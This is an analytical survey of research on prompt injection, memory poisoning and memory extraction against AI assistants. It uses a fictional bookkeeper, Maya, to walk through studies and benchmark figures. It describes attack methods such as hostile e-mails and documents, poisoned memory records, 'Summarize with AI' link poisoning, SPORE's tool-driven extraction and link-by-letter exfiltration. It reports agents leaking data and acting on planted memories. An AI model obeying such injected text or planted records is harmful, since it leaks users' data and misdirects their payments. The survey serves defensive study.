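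The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. Some made Gemini produce spam or offensive text, and others deleted calendar events or sent out the contents of e-mails. In one researcher's flat, an attack opened the windows and turned on the boiler. Gemini could also open other apps on the phone, so an invitation could start a video stream through Zoom or reveal the user's location through the browser. One group of attacks wrote to Gemini's long-term memory, so those attacks were also memory poisoning.

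To rate the danger, the researchers adapted a risk standard from the car industry. They gave each attack a score $s_i$ from 0 to 3 on six factors: the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time it needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. The likelihood is the average:

$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i$$

Suppose a beginner with a laptop can prepare an attack in under a day and launch it at any time, knowing only the victim's e-mail address, but the attack works only if the victim then asks a routine question. Its likelihood score is $(3+3+2+3+3+2)/6 \approx 2.7$, and a score of 2.4 or more counts as very likely. Impact is rated by the worst result for money, daily operations, safety or privacy, so stealing someone's e-mails is critical on privacy grounds alone. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high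 to critical.

The six factors don't include how often Gemini follows the instructions, so a high rating means an attack is easy to attempt and harmful if it works. The videos show that the attacks can work, but not how often.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with measures at three of the five links: classifiers that try to catch injected instructions before the model follows them, user confirmations for sensitive actions, and stricter handling of web addresses, which closes one route for sending data out. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

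### Personal data in a banking task

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower experiment, which measured how much an agent would leak of the data it sees while working. The experiment used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for testing agents. A fictional banking agent with 11 tools worked through 16 user tasks, and its data contained planted instructions to e-mail the customer's details to an outsider. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the system retrieved its data, which a real attacker usually would not know.

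Averaged over four versions of the attack, most of the six models leaked something in about 20 per cent of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40 per cent. The choice of data made a large difference:

- When the attacker asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.
- When the attacker left the password out and asked for details such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93 per cent of cases.
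- When the attacker asked for the password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the password in 18.75 per cent of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5 per cent.

When the request included two other details, some models that had protected the password began to leak it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped leaking it. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result may be noise, since 18.75 per cent of 16 tasks is only three tasks.

The refusals fit the contrast with jailbreaking. Safety training seems to have taught these models that sharing passwords is dangerous, so they refused even after the injected text had misled them. The training gave much less protection to addresses and bank balances, which an assistant often has good reason to send.

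When the team extended the test to 48 tasks, the average success rate fell to about 15 per cent. None of AgentDojo's built-in defences prevented every leak. The agent was most likely to leak data when its real task involved extracting data or authorising something, because the attack then resembled that task. By that reasoning, Maya's assistant is more exposed when it collects a client's figures for a tax return than when it books a meeting.

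### How often injection succeeds against 2026 models

The models in both studies are now out of date. The best current models resist injection much better, but the published rates vary so widely that citing a single figure would be misleading.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and its makers chose attacks that worked on more than one model. The figures below are the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds.

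| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

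$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For Sol, that gives about 38 per cent after fifteen attempts, nearly twice the measured 20 per cent. The successes must therefore cluster in scenarios that are easy to attack, while other scenarios withstand repeated attempts. An average rate is little help in judging which kind Maya's set-up is.

OpenAI's own tests rank its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is significantly more robust than Sol, but its safety overview gives no rate.

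Anthropic also tested its models against attackers that refine their text after seeing what the model does. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking:

| Setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
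|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding row shows that a system can be vulnerable even when few attack attempts succeed. Only about one in 180 attempts succeeded, but Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario and broke a third of them. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt.

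The zeros in the browser row are impressive, but they apply to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards switched on, and each scenario faced only ten attempts. They don't confirm The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent of scenarios. Without the safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 in the browser succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time, even though the same model came second in the Gray Swan benchmark. A developer who builds a product on a Claude model without comparable safeguards can't assume the same result.

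Comparing models from different companies requires even more care. Shade's developers trained it against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against using Shade's results to compare models.

Tests from outside the big developers give higher figures. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6 per cent of attack runs succeeded when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4 per cent under a stricter automatic check. These averages cover many models, some as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the figure for Opus 5. *LivePI* (2026) compared the places where an attacker can put the malicious text. Attacks by e-mail succeeded between 2 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but attacks through a group chat worked on every model. This suggests that the group chat attacks worked partly because of how the software handled chat messages.

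Older figures show that success rates depend heavily on how attempts are counted. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The competition's figure is lower partly because it includes every failed attempt by every participant, skilled or not.

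Better attackers also raise the success rate against the same model. OpenAI recreated that competition's scenarios for GPT-5.1 and found that human testers succeeded in 13 per cent of them, while its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84 per cent.

These percentages don't measure the chance that Maya will lose data in a given week. The tests mostly assume that the attack reaches the assistant and that the assistant reads it, and Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the attack. In the competition, attackers could also read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking Maya would know much less, but her assistant may read thousands of messages a year, and a single successful attack is enough for her to lose data.

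### A leak, an action or a false answer

The competition included a scenario close to Maya's working day. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails, and a message disguised as marketing contains instructions to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline, though no data leaves the account. To count as a success, an attack generally also had to leave no sign in the assistant's final reply, so the user would have no reason to look further.

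Some attacks produce only a false answer. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's software recommends an interview. Similarly, a supplier's e-mail could make Maya's assistant tell her that an inflated invoice matches the agreed price. She would then pay it herself, so the attacker would not need to inject a tool call.

An investigator therefore can't tell whether prompt injection occurred just from whether client data was stolen. If tax returns have gone missing, the investigator needs to find out where the request came from. After an injection, the hostile e-mail may still be in Maya's inbox, and a detailed log would show that the assistant forwarded the returns just after reading that e-mail, from her own session rather than an unfamiliar one. The investigator should also check whether the assistant saved anything to long-term memory while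 the hostile text was in its context window, because deleting the e-mail would not remove that record.

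## Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning is an attack on what an assistant has stored, such as the false note about the building firm's bank account. Maya's third theft went through four stages:

- Write: the assistant read a stranger's document and saved the note.
- Persist: the note was still in memory three weeks later.
- Retrieve: Maya asked for a refund to the firm, and the memory system put the note in the context window.
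- Act: the model filled in the attacker's account number.

The money would have been safe if the attack had failed at any stage. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures writing, retrieval and use separately, because a hostile record may be stored in memory but unrelated to what the user later asks. In that case, someone who looked only at the final result might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted it.

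The chance that the whole attack works is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

Persistence has no factor of its own. The memory system can't retrieve a record that has gone, so deletion lowers the second factor.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant saves the false note 60 per cent of the time, retrieves a saved note 90 per cent of the time when Maya asks for a refund to the firm, and relies on a retrieved note 50 per cent of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. If Maya asks about train times instead, retrieval and use might each drop to 10 per cent, and the probability of success falls to 0.006.

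The note has to be written only once, but it can be retrieved and used every time Maya deals with the firm. Over five refund requests, if each were independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.55⁵), or about 57 per cent. More requests could never raise it above 60 per cent, the chance that the note exists. Real requests aren't independent, since a model that ignores a note once will probably ignore it again, so the true figure would be between 27 and 57 per cent.

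### After the attacker has gone

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as a preference and misdirect every later invoice, long after the e-mail has left the context window and without further action by the attacker. Closing the session doesn't help, because it clears the context window but not the memory store.

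A test that covers only one session can't detect memory poisoning. MemoryDojo therefore adds hostile text to a single tool result and then runs ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. It doesn't count anything the agent does in the session where it first reads the text.

The benchmark also separates two ways the hostile content can come back. In persistence, the memory system retrieves the original record. In propagation, the assistant acts on that record and then saves a new memory of what it did. If Maya finds and deletes the false note, her assistant may still have a record that it refunded the building firm at the new account. That record is accurate, so she has less reason to suspect it.

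Yang and colleagues ran 155 task sequences on five memory systems and found all of them susceptible to poisoning, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the hostile text to each system raised the attack's success rate by roughly 2 to 31 per cent. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, which did worst of the eight models in the Gray Swan benchmark, so a stronger model might well have done better.

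### Documents, links and forged requests

Hostile documents are the best-studied way in, and they reach the assistant just as Maya's hostile e-mail did. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four circumstances in which the assistant then saves something:

- The text tells it to.
- The developer's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
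- The software condenses a long session into a summary, for example because the context window is full.
- The agent turns a job it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

The hostile text needs to contain a command only in the first case, because in the others the model selects what to save. In tests on OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, the attacks succeeded about half the time on average, and an agent that wrote and retrieved memories more readily was easier to poison.

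*When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, demonstrates an attack through the summary an assistant keeps of a session. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the victim asked it to read a web page containing hostile text. The text targeted the process that summarises the session afterwards, so the assistant's answer in the chat looked normal. Bedrock then added the summary, including the attacker's instructions, to the assistant's own instructions in later sessions. The researchers had left Bedrock's guardrails off, and Amazon says that turning on the one for prompt attacks effectively protects against this. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a protected assistant.

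A link can put hostile text into the user's own message. Most major assistants accept web addresses that open a chat with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were placing such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The filled-in text contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because this text arrives in Maya's message, marking retrieved content as untrusted doesn't stop it. Dash and colleagues' threat model doesn't cover this attack, because they assume that the attacker can't put messages in the user's channel.

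Over 60 days of e-mail traffic, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Anyone can do the same with free tools that add such buttons and are advertised as a way to get cited by AI assistants. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning and compares it to adware and to the manipulation of search rankings.

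This is good evidence that people try to poison memories outside the laboratory, but Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract with the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. The true number of companies could also be higher than 31, because Microsoft counted only links in e-mails and many of these buttons are on web pages.

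An attacker can also write to a memory that many people share. If a company runs one agent for all its customers and the agent learns from past exchanges, any customer can try to plant a record by asking it questions, and the agent may later retrieve that record for another customer. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), research on defences has concentrated on these attacks, known as MINJA attacks, and on AgentPoison. Dash and colleagues criticise AgentPoison for assuming direct access to the memory. Neither attack fits an assistant like Maya's, because no other customer can reach its memory.

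An attacker can use a forged web request to add a memory without having to manipulate the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) applies an old web attack, cross-site request forgery, to assistants built into a browser. Suppose Maya visits a hostile page while logged in to such an assistant. The page makes her browser send a request to the address where the assistant's software accepts new memories, and the browser automatically attaches her login cookie. If the software doesn't check where the request came from, it saves whatever the attacker put in the request, and the model first processes that record when it retrieves it.

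The chance of a successful write by this route depends on the web software, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would be exposed. However, the attacker never obtains Maya's session token and normally can't read the site's responses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian present the attack as a constructed scenario and did not test it.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

A hostile record can contain an instruction, such as to copy every invoice to an outside address, or it can contain false information. The note about the building firm gives a wrong account number and contains no instruction. When Maya asks for a refund, the assistant prepares the payment with that number. A model that followed only Maya's instructions would prepare the same payment.

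Training a model to ignore strangers' commands therefore does little against a planted fact once it is in memory, and it may not stop the assistant from saving the fact either. Dash and colleagues describe fabricated facts that an assistant saves because they look like useful information, and point out that such text contains no pattern for a filter to catch. A command to remember something has recognisable wording, but somebody has to ring the building firm to find out that the account number is false.

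False preferences fall between false facts and instructions. A record that Maya likes invoices copied to a certain address is a claim about her, but the assistant treats it as a standing instruction. *Hidden in Memory* found that poisoned memories were most effective when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model could follow them while appearing to do what the user wanted.

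An attacker can also plant a false precedent, a made-up record of a successful job, for the agent to copy. Some agents also refine their own saved procedures. According to Dash and colleagues, these agents treat every run without an error as confirmation of the procedure, so a hostile step can become more firmly embedded with each use.

### How often a document can plant a memory

*Hidden in Memory*, from May 2026, assumes an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The attacker can't see the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's memories, can't read or write the memory store, and isn't present in any later session. The researchers used another language model to search for a reusable template that works in many different documents and into which an attacker can insert any false memory.

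They tested whether the assistant would save a false memory, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personality in 500 pairs, and was meant to change how the assistant used its tools in the other 200. They then tested 400 of these memories in new sessions without the document. They supplied these memories themselves, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few tool-related ones for a fair comparison.

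The table shows results for assistants that write their own memories. The last column covers tasks related to the planted memory.

| Model | Saved false memory about the user | Saved false memory about tool use | Followed it in a tool task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
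| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The models differ far more in what they save than in how they use it afterwards. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a tool-related memory and was more likely than the others to refuse openly, which would at least have alerted Maya. But once such a memory was in its context window, Sonnet 4.6 followed it in most related tasks.

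For tool tasks, the memory system found the hostile record 94 to 98 per cent of the time when the new task was related to it and 13 to 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't. An attacker who wants to redirect Maya's refunds only needs the note to come up when she asks about refunds, and the note is less likely to attract attention if it rarely comes up otherwise.

The researchers also estimated the success rate of the whole attack. For related questions, it ranged across models from 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for memories about the user and from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for memories about tool use. For unrelated questions, it did not exceed 5 per cent for any model.

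The surrounding software explains part of the variation. Some products leave memory to a separate program, which in this experiment saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer. Every model resisted attacks better under that arrangement, because hostile content had to get into the answer before it could reach memory. The results also depended heavily on which model ran the separate program. Averaged over six assistants, 24.3 per cent of attacks succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

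The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites, using attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25 cases. Because the attacks were preselected, Claude's result is not comparable with the 6.5 per cent in the table. The test confirms that attacks that succeed in the laboratory also work on the real product, but it does not measure how often a new attack would work.

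### What the planted record does later

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) followed planted records through five later sessions of Nanobot, a small open-source agent similar to OpenClaw. Nanobot adds its whole memory file to the system prompt at the start of every session, so retrieval is certain and the formula reduces to the chance of planting a record times the chance that the agent acts on it.

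The 101 attack tasks were all scored by fixed rules instead of a language model. In 35, the attacker wanted the assistant to act immediately, as in an ordinary prompt injection. In 36, the hostile text had to get into memory and take effect when the user later asked about a related subject.

| Model | Immediate attack succeeded | Record planted in memory | Record acted on in at least one later session |
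|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| GLM-5 | 34.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

In the remaining 30 tasks, the attacker tried to add an entry to the agent's list of scheduled jobs. By default, Nanobot wakes every half hour, reads that list and carries out the jobs on it, even when the user is asleep. The list is stored like any other memory, but the agent can act on an entry without a question from the user. GPT-5.4 accepted 3.3 per cent of the hostile jobs and Qwen3 accepted 93.3 per cent. Every model then carried out most of the jobs it had accepted.

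Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for an attacker is planting a record, and that most models act on a planted record almost automatically. That fits *Hidden in Memory*, but the percentages are based on few cases. GPT-5.4 followed planted content every time, but that result is based on about three memories and one scheduled job. The exception was GLM-5, which acted on about four of its nine planted memories. It never questioned the memories, but it asked for confirmation before sending anything to an unfamiliar address and skipped the step when nobody confirmed.

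The rate at which agents acted on the records didn't fall steadily over the five sessions. When the researchers told three of the models that they could inspect and correct their own files, none deleted or changed an entry. But each session began with the same stored files and the same request, so there was little reason for the result to change. Maya's assistant would have written dozens of other notes in three weeks, and an assistant that retrieves only a few records at a time might miss the false one. For this reason, MemoryDojo includes a harder test in which the agent has about 48 earlier sessions in memory before the attack begins.

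The two studies report very different results for GPT-5.4, which saved at least 97 per cent of hostile memories in *Hidden in Memory* but 8.3 per cent in the study by Xu and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacker's effort. *Hidden in Memory* also tried a simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, and GPT-5.4 then saved only 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance and didn't refine them by trial and error. The studies also used different agent software, and both tested models that have since had successors.

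### Users who shape their own memory

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who is trying to get around the operator's safety rules. The user first mentions something harmless, such as a job, a hobby or a research project, and the assistant saves it. Later, the user makes a request that the model would normally refuse. The memory system retrieves the saved detail because it is on the same subject, and the model treats it as evidence that the request is innocent. Neither message has to contain an instruction to ignore the rules.

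*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested how memory affected six models' compliance with harmful requests, using three memory systems and OpenClaw. Without memory, the models complied with an average of 3.1 per cent of the requests. With memory, the average rose to between 19.4 and 23.1 per cent, depending on the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0 per cent to between 17.5 and 22 per cent. For OpenClaw, the researchers put the memories directly into its files, so that part of the study measured only the effect of memories already in place.

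This is memory poisoning if the background is false and the user planted it to produce this effect. But the same effect can occur when everything in memory is true. In the study, truthful memories roughly doubled how often models told users what they wanted to hear, from about 19 per cent to between 40 and 45 per cent. Nobody attacked anything in those cases, and if they counted as poisoning, every badly used memory would be a security incident.

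### A write reveals nothing

The stranger who planted the false note never saw Maya's client files. Write access to a memory doesn't give an attacker read access, and an attacker who works through a document doesn't learn whether the write succeeded. The companies behind the summary buttons gain a favourable mention but learn nothing from the planted memory about the people who clicked.

A poisoned memory discloses data only if a later step sends the data out. In Unit 42's demonstration, the planted instructions made the travel assistant send the user's conversation history to the attacker's server, using its tool for opening web pages.

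Memories meant to steal data also seem harder to plant than those meant to sabotage the user's work. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.4 saved 26.1 per cent of the data-stealing memories and 37.6 per cent of the sabotage ones, averaged over three attack methods and five defence settings. Sonnet 4.6 saved one data-stealing memory in 675 attempts.

Maya's loss required no exfiltration. She has lost money and has a false record to delete, but unless the logs show that data left her account, she has no reason to tell her forty clients that their data was stolen.

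## Memory extraction by attackers without the user's access

An attacker with no token for Maya's account can still obtain her client notes through memory extraction, which means getting the assistant to disclose them. Maya may lose the same records the token thief took, but here the assistant reveals them during its normal operation.

The attacker can be in one of three positions:

- another user of an agent that keeps everyone's records in one memory;
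- the maker of a tool that the user has connected to the assistant;
- a correspondent, meaning any outsider who exchanges messages with the assistant or whose website it visits.

An assistant that retrieves memories by similarity puts only a few of them in the context window at each step, and the model can disclose only what is there. An outsider who wants more has to make the assistant search again with a different query, and much of the research is about how to choose that query.

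### Another user of a shared memory

Some agents save every request with the solution they found, and later retrieve similar pairs as worked examples. If an agent's users share one memory, those examples include other users' requests. In a hospital, a clinician's question about a treatment may itself reveal something about the patient.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack by someone who can only type requests to such an agent. The first part of each request specifies the retrieved examples, since a vague request to repeat everything doesn't distinguish them from the system prompt and tool descriptions. The second part specifies an output format that the agent can produce in its usual work. A shopping agent that only searches and clicks can't write out a list, but it can type one into the shop's search box.

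One request brings out at most $k$ records, the number the agent retrieves at a time. The attacker therefore sends many varied requests and pools the results. If $o_j$ is the set of stored requests that the $j$-th attempt brings out, the total after $n$ attempts is the union of those sets:

$$Q = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} o_j, \qquad |Q| \le n \times k$$

The attacker reaches the upper limit only if no record is extracted twice. To see how close a real attack gets, the researchers gave two agents 200 records each, ran both on GPT-4o and sent each 30 requests.

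| Agent | Records per retrieval | Upper limit for 30 requests | Different records retrieved | Different records extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, which answers questions about health records | 4 | 120 | 55 | 50 |
| RAP, which shops online | 3 | 90 | 27 | 26 |

The attacker extracted nearly every record that reached the context window. The main obstacle was that different requests kept retrieving the same records.

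The amount of overlap depends on how the agent measures similarity. EHRAgent used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers switched it to embeddings, the same attack extracted 20 records instead of 50. But an attacker who works out which measure the agent uses can adapt to it. Against the shopping agent, starting each request with a different subject, such as a type of product, raised the number of different records retrieved in 50 attempts from 35 to 84. Some of those records never appeared in the output, perhaps because the added words weakened the request.

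The researchers conclude that a larger memory is riskier, since the number of extracted records generally grew with the size of the store. For EHRAgent, the number rose from 31 out of 50 records to 59 out of 500, but the share fell from 62 per cent to 12 per cent. A patient whose details are in one record is therefore less likely to have them extracted from the larger store, even though the hospital loses more records overall.

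Both agents kept all their users' records together. If the agent gives each user a separate store, the attack fails. With $D_u$ for the records of user $u$, a search on that user's behalf can return only

$$LTM(x, u) \subseteq D_u$$

whatever text $x$ the user types. An attacker who logs in as an ordinary customer can retrieve only the attacker's own records, and thirty or three thousand varied requests still produce a union of those. Better wording doesn't help, because the software selects the store before the model reads anything. Gao and colleagues call extraction by another user "impossible by construction" under this arrangement, and the MEXTRA researchers also accept that it would limit their attack.

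This protection works only if the software checks identifiers correctly and each person has a separate identifier. If Maya took on two bookkeepers and all three used one assistant account, each could extract whatever the others had told it. A business that shares its customer-service agent's memory across customers, so that the agent can learn from all of them, can't rely on separation either.

Separation also does not protect material that an agent is meant to consult for everyone. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking questions to rebuild the document collections and databases behind an agent's tools. They recovered 74.3 per cent of the records on average when they had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. They distinguish this from memory extraction because the material is outside the agent's memory. The victim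 is also different, and is usually a business that paid to compile the collection.

### The maker of a connected tool

Suppose an assistant stores each customer's notes separately, and one customer, Maya, connects a free tool that checks company registration numbers. If the tool's maker is hostile, the tool can get Maya's assistant to search her notes. The search runs under Maya's identifier, so the memory system correctly returns her notes. Separating users' memories therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

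Gao and colleagues built an attack for this position, called SPORE. Because a tool's reply is the key for the next memory search, the tool's maker can influence which records come up, and then receive them in the parameters of the next tool call:

$$\text{tool's reply} \rightarrow \text{memory search} \rightarrow \text{retrieved records} \rightarrow \text{parameters of the next call} \rightarrow \text{tool}$$

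The obvious extraction method, putting an instruction and a subject in the same reply, works badly because the memory system turns the whole reply into one embedding. If each reply tells the model to send back what it retrieves about a subject, the repeated instruction makes the embeddings similar, so replies about health and about finance bring back overlapping records.

SPORE sends the instruction and the subject at different times. The tool's first reply contains only the instruction, which stays in the session's recent history, and each later reply contains only a subject. The tool's maker chooses the next subject based on the records received so far, picking one either just beyond the topics already covered or far from all of them. Before the assistant reaches its cap on tool calls, a final reply can leave behind an instruction that restarts the extraction later.

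The researchers tested three scenarios. The victim's memory held 200 records from a collection of medical consultations, and the main tests used GPT-5 mini. They also ran the attack on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with the same kind of test data.

| Scenario | What the user does | Records extracted, laboratory | Dify | Coze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Makes 200 requests, all of which trigger the tool | 80.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
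| Occasional use, same session | Triggers the tool 20 times and carries on with other requests after each | 47.0% | 46.5% | 67.5% |
| One use, then new sessions | Triggers the tool once, then makes 200 other requests in new sessions | 76.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

Gao and colleagues describe the first scenario as having unlimited triggers, which in practice meant 200. Separating the instruction from the subject made a large difference. They also adapted three earlier attacks to the same position, with the instruction and the subject in one reply. The best of these extracted 30.0 per cent, and their adaptation of MEXTRA extracted 3.0 per cent.

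A victim would also most easily notice a problem during frequent use. The user received a proper answer to only 61.5 per cent of the 200 requests, so about 77 went wrong. Maya would probably have disconnected a registration checker that failed so often long before its maker had collected 160 records.

In the second scenario, the tool's maker has fewer chances to extract records. A single trigger yielded 14.0 per cent of the records, and five yielded 25.0 per cent. After each trigger, the extraction continued during the user's unrelated requests until the hostile instruction dropped out of the session's recent history.

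The third scenario was meant to be the hardest for the attacker, but in the laboratory it yielded far more than the second. This was because the tool used memory poisoning to help extract data, getting the assistant to save the restart instruction in long-term memory. The 200 later requests were also about the user's recent plans, the subject the researchers had attached to that instruction, so the memory system kept retrieving it. When the requests had little to do with that subject, extraction fell to 42.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues argue that people often ask assistants everyday questions about their plans, but at one a day Maya would need more than six months to ask 200 of them.

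SPORE works only if the model obeys the tool's first reply. It was tested on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model, none of which was among the models most resistant to injection in 2026. A model like Claude Opus 5 might refuse at the first step and reveal nothing, but nobody has published a test of SPORE on such a model.

The maker of a tool that serves many users may also be able to link each extracted record to a person, because some tools require a login and the access token that the assistant presents may state who the user is. Gao and colleagues therefore propose, but did not test, separating memory by tool as well as by user, so that a registration checker could never receive a client's tax history.

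A tool's maker can also steal data without steering the memory search. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack in which the hostile text is in the tool's description. The software loads that description into the context window as soon as the user connects the tool, so the text takes effect before anyone uses the tool. The example tool posed as a spelling and compliance checker, and its description instructed the model to send it the entire conversation whenever a common phrase appeared. The trigger could instead be digits in the format of a bank account number, and the tool would then do nothing suspicious until such a number appeared.

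This attack steals the current conversation, not the memory store, so Maya's long-term notes leak only if the assistant has retrieved them into that conversation. Trail of Bits notes that the theft can continue for weeks or months while the tool stays installed. In that time, Maya would probably discuss most of her clients with the assistant. Trail of Bits showed that the method works but didn't measure how often. The models of early 2025 were also easier to mislead than current ones.

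### A correspondent who deals with the assistant

An attacker who e-mails an assistant to ask for its secrets may not get them. On his blog, Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to e-mail his OpenClaw assistant and get it to reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded, although the volume of mail got the assistant's Google account suspended.

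The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials in response to anything in an e-mail. This setup probably made the secret harder to extract than most of what an assistant remembers. In the banking experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, models that withheld a password still disclosed addresses and account balances.

Ayush Paul obtained facts of that more ordinary kind in *The Memory Heist*, published in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had designed Claude's tool for opening web pages to prevent this sort of theft. The tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's own search had returned, so a hostile page couldn't get Claude to add Maya's details to an address and visit it.

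However, the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that claimed assistants had to identify their users. It offered links arranged by letter, and the sequence of pages Claude requested spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to Paul. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the address would have seen nothing odd.

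Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on external pages, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports.

Each page visit leaked only one of 26 letters, or $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. A twelve-letter name therefore takes twelve visits, and a 1,500-character client note would take about 1,500. Even a short note would need far more visits than an assistant normally makes for one request. The method suits a few short facts, though a name and an employer are enough to make a fraudulent e-mail more convincing.

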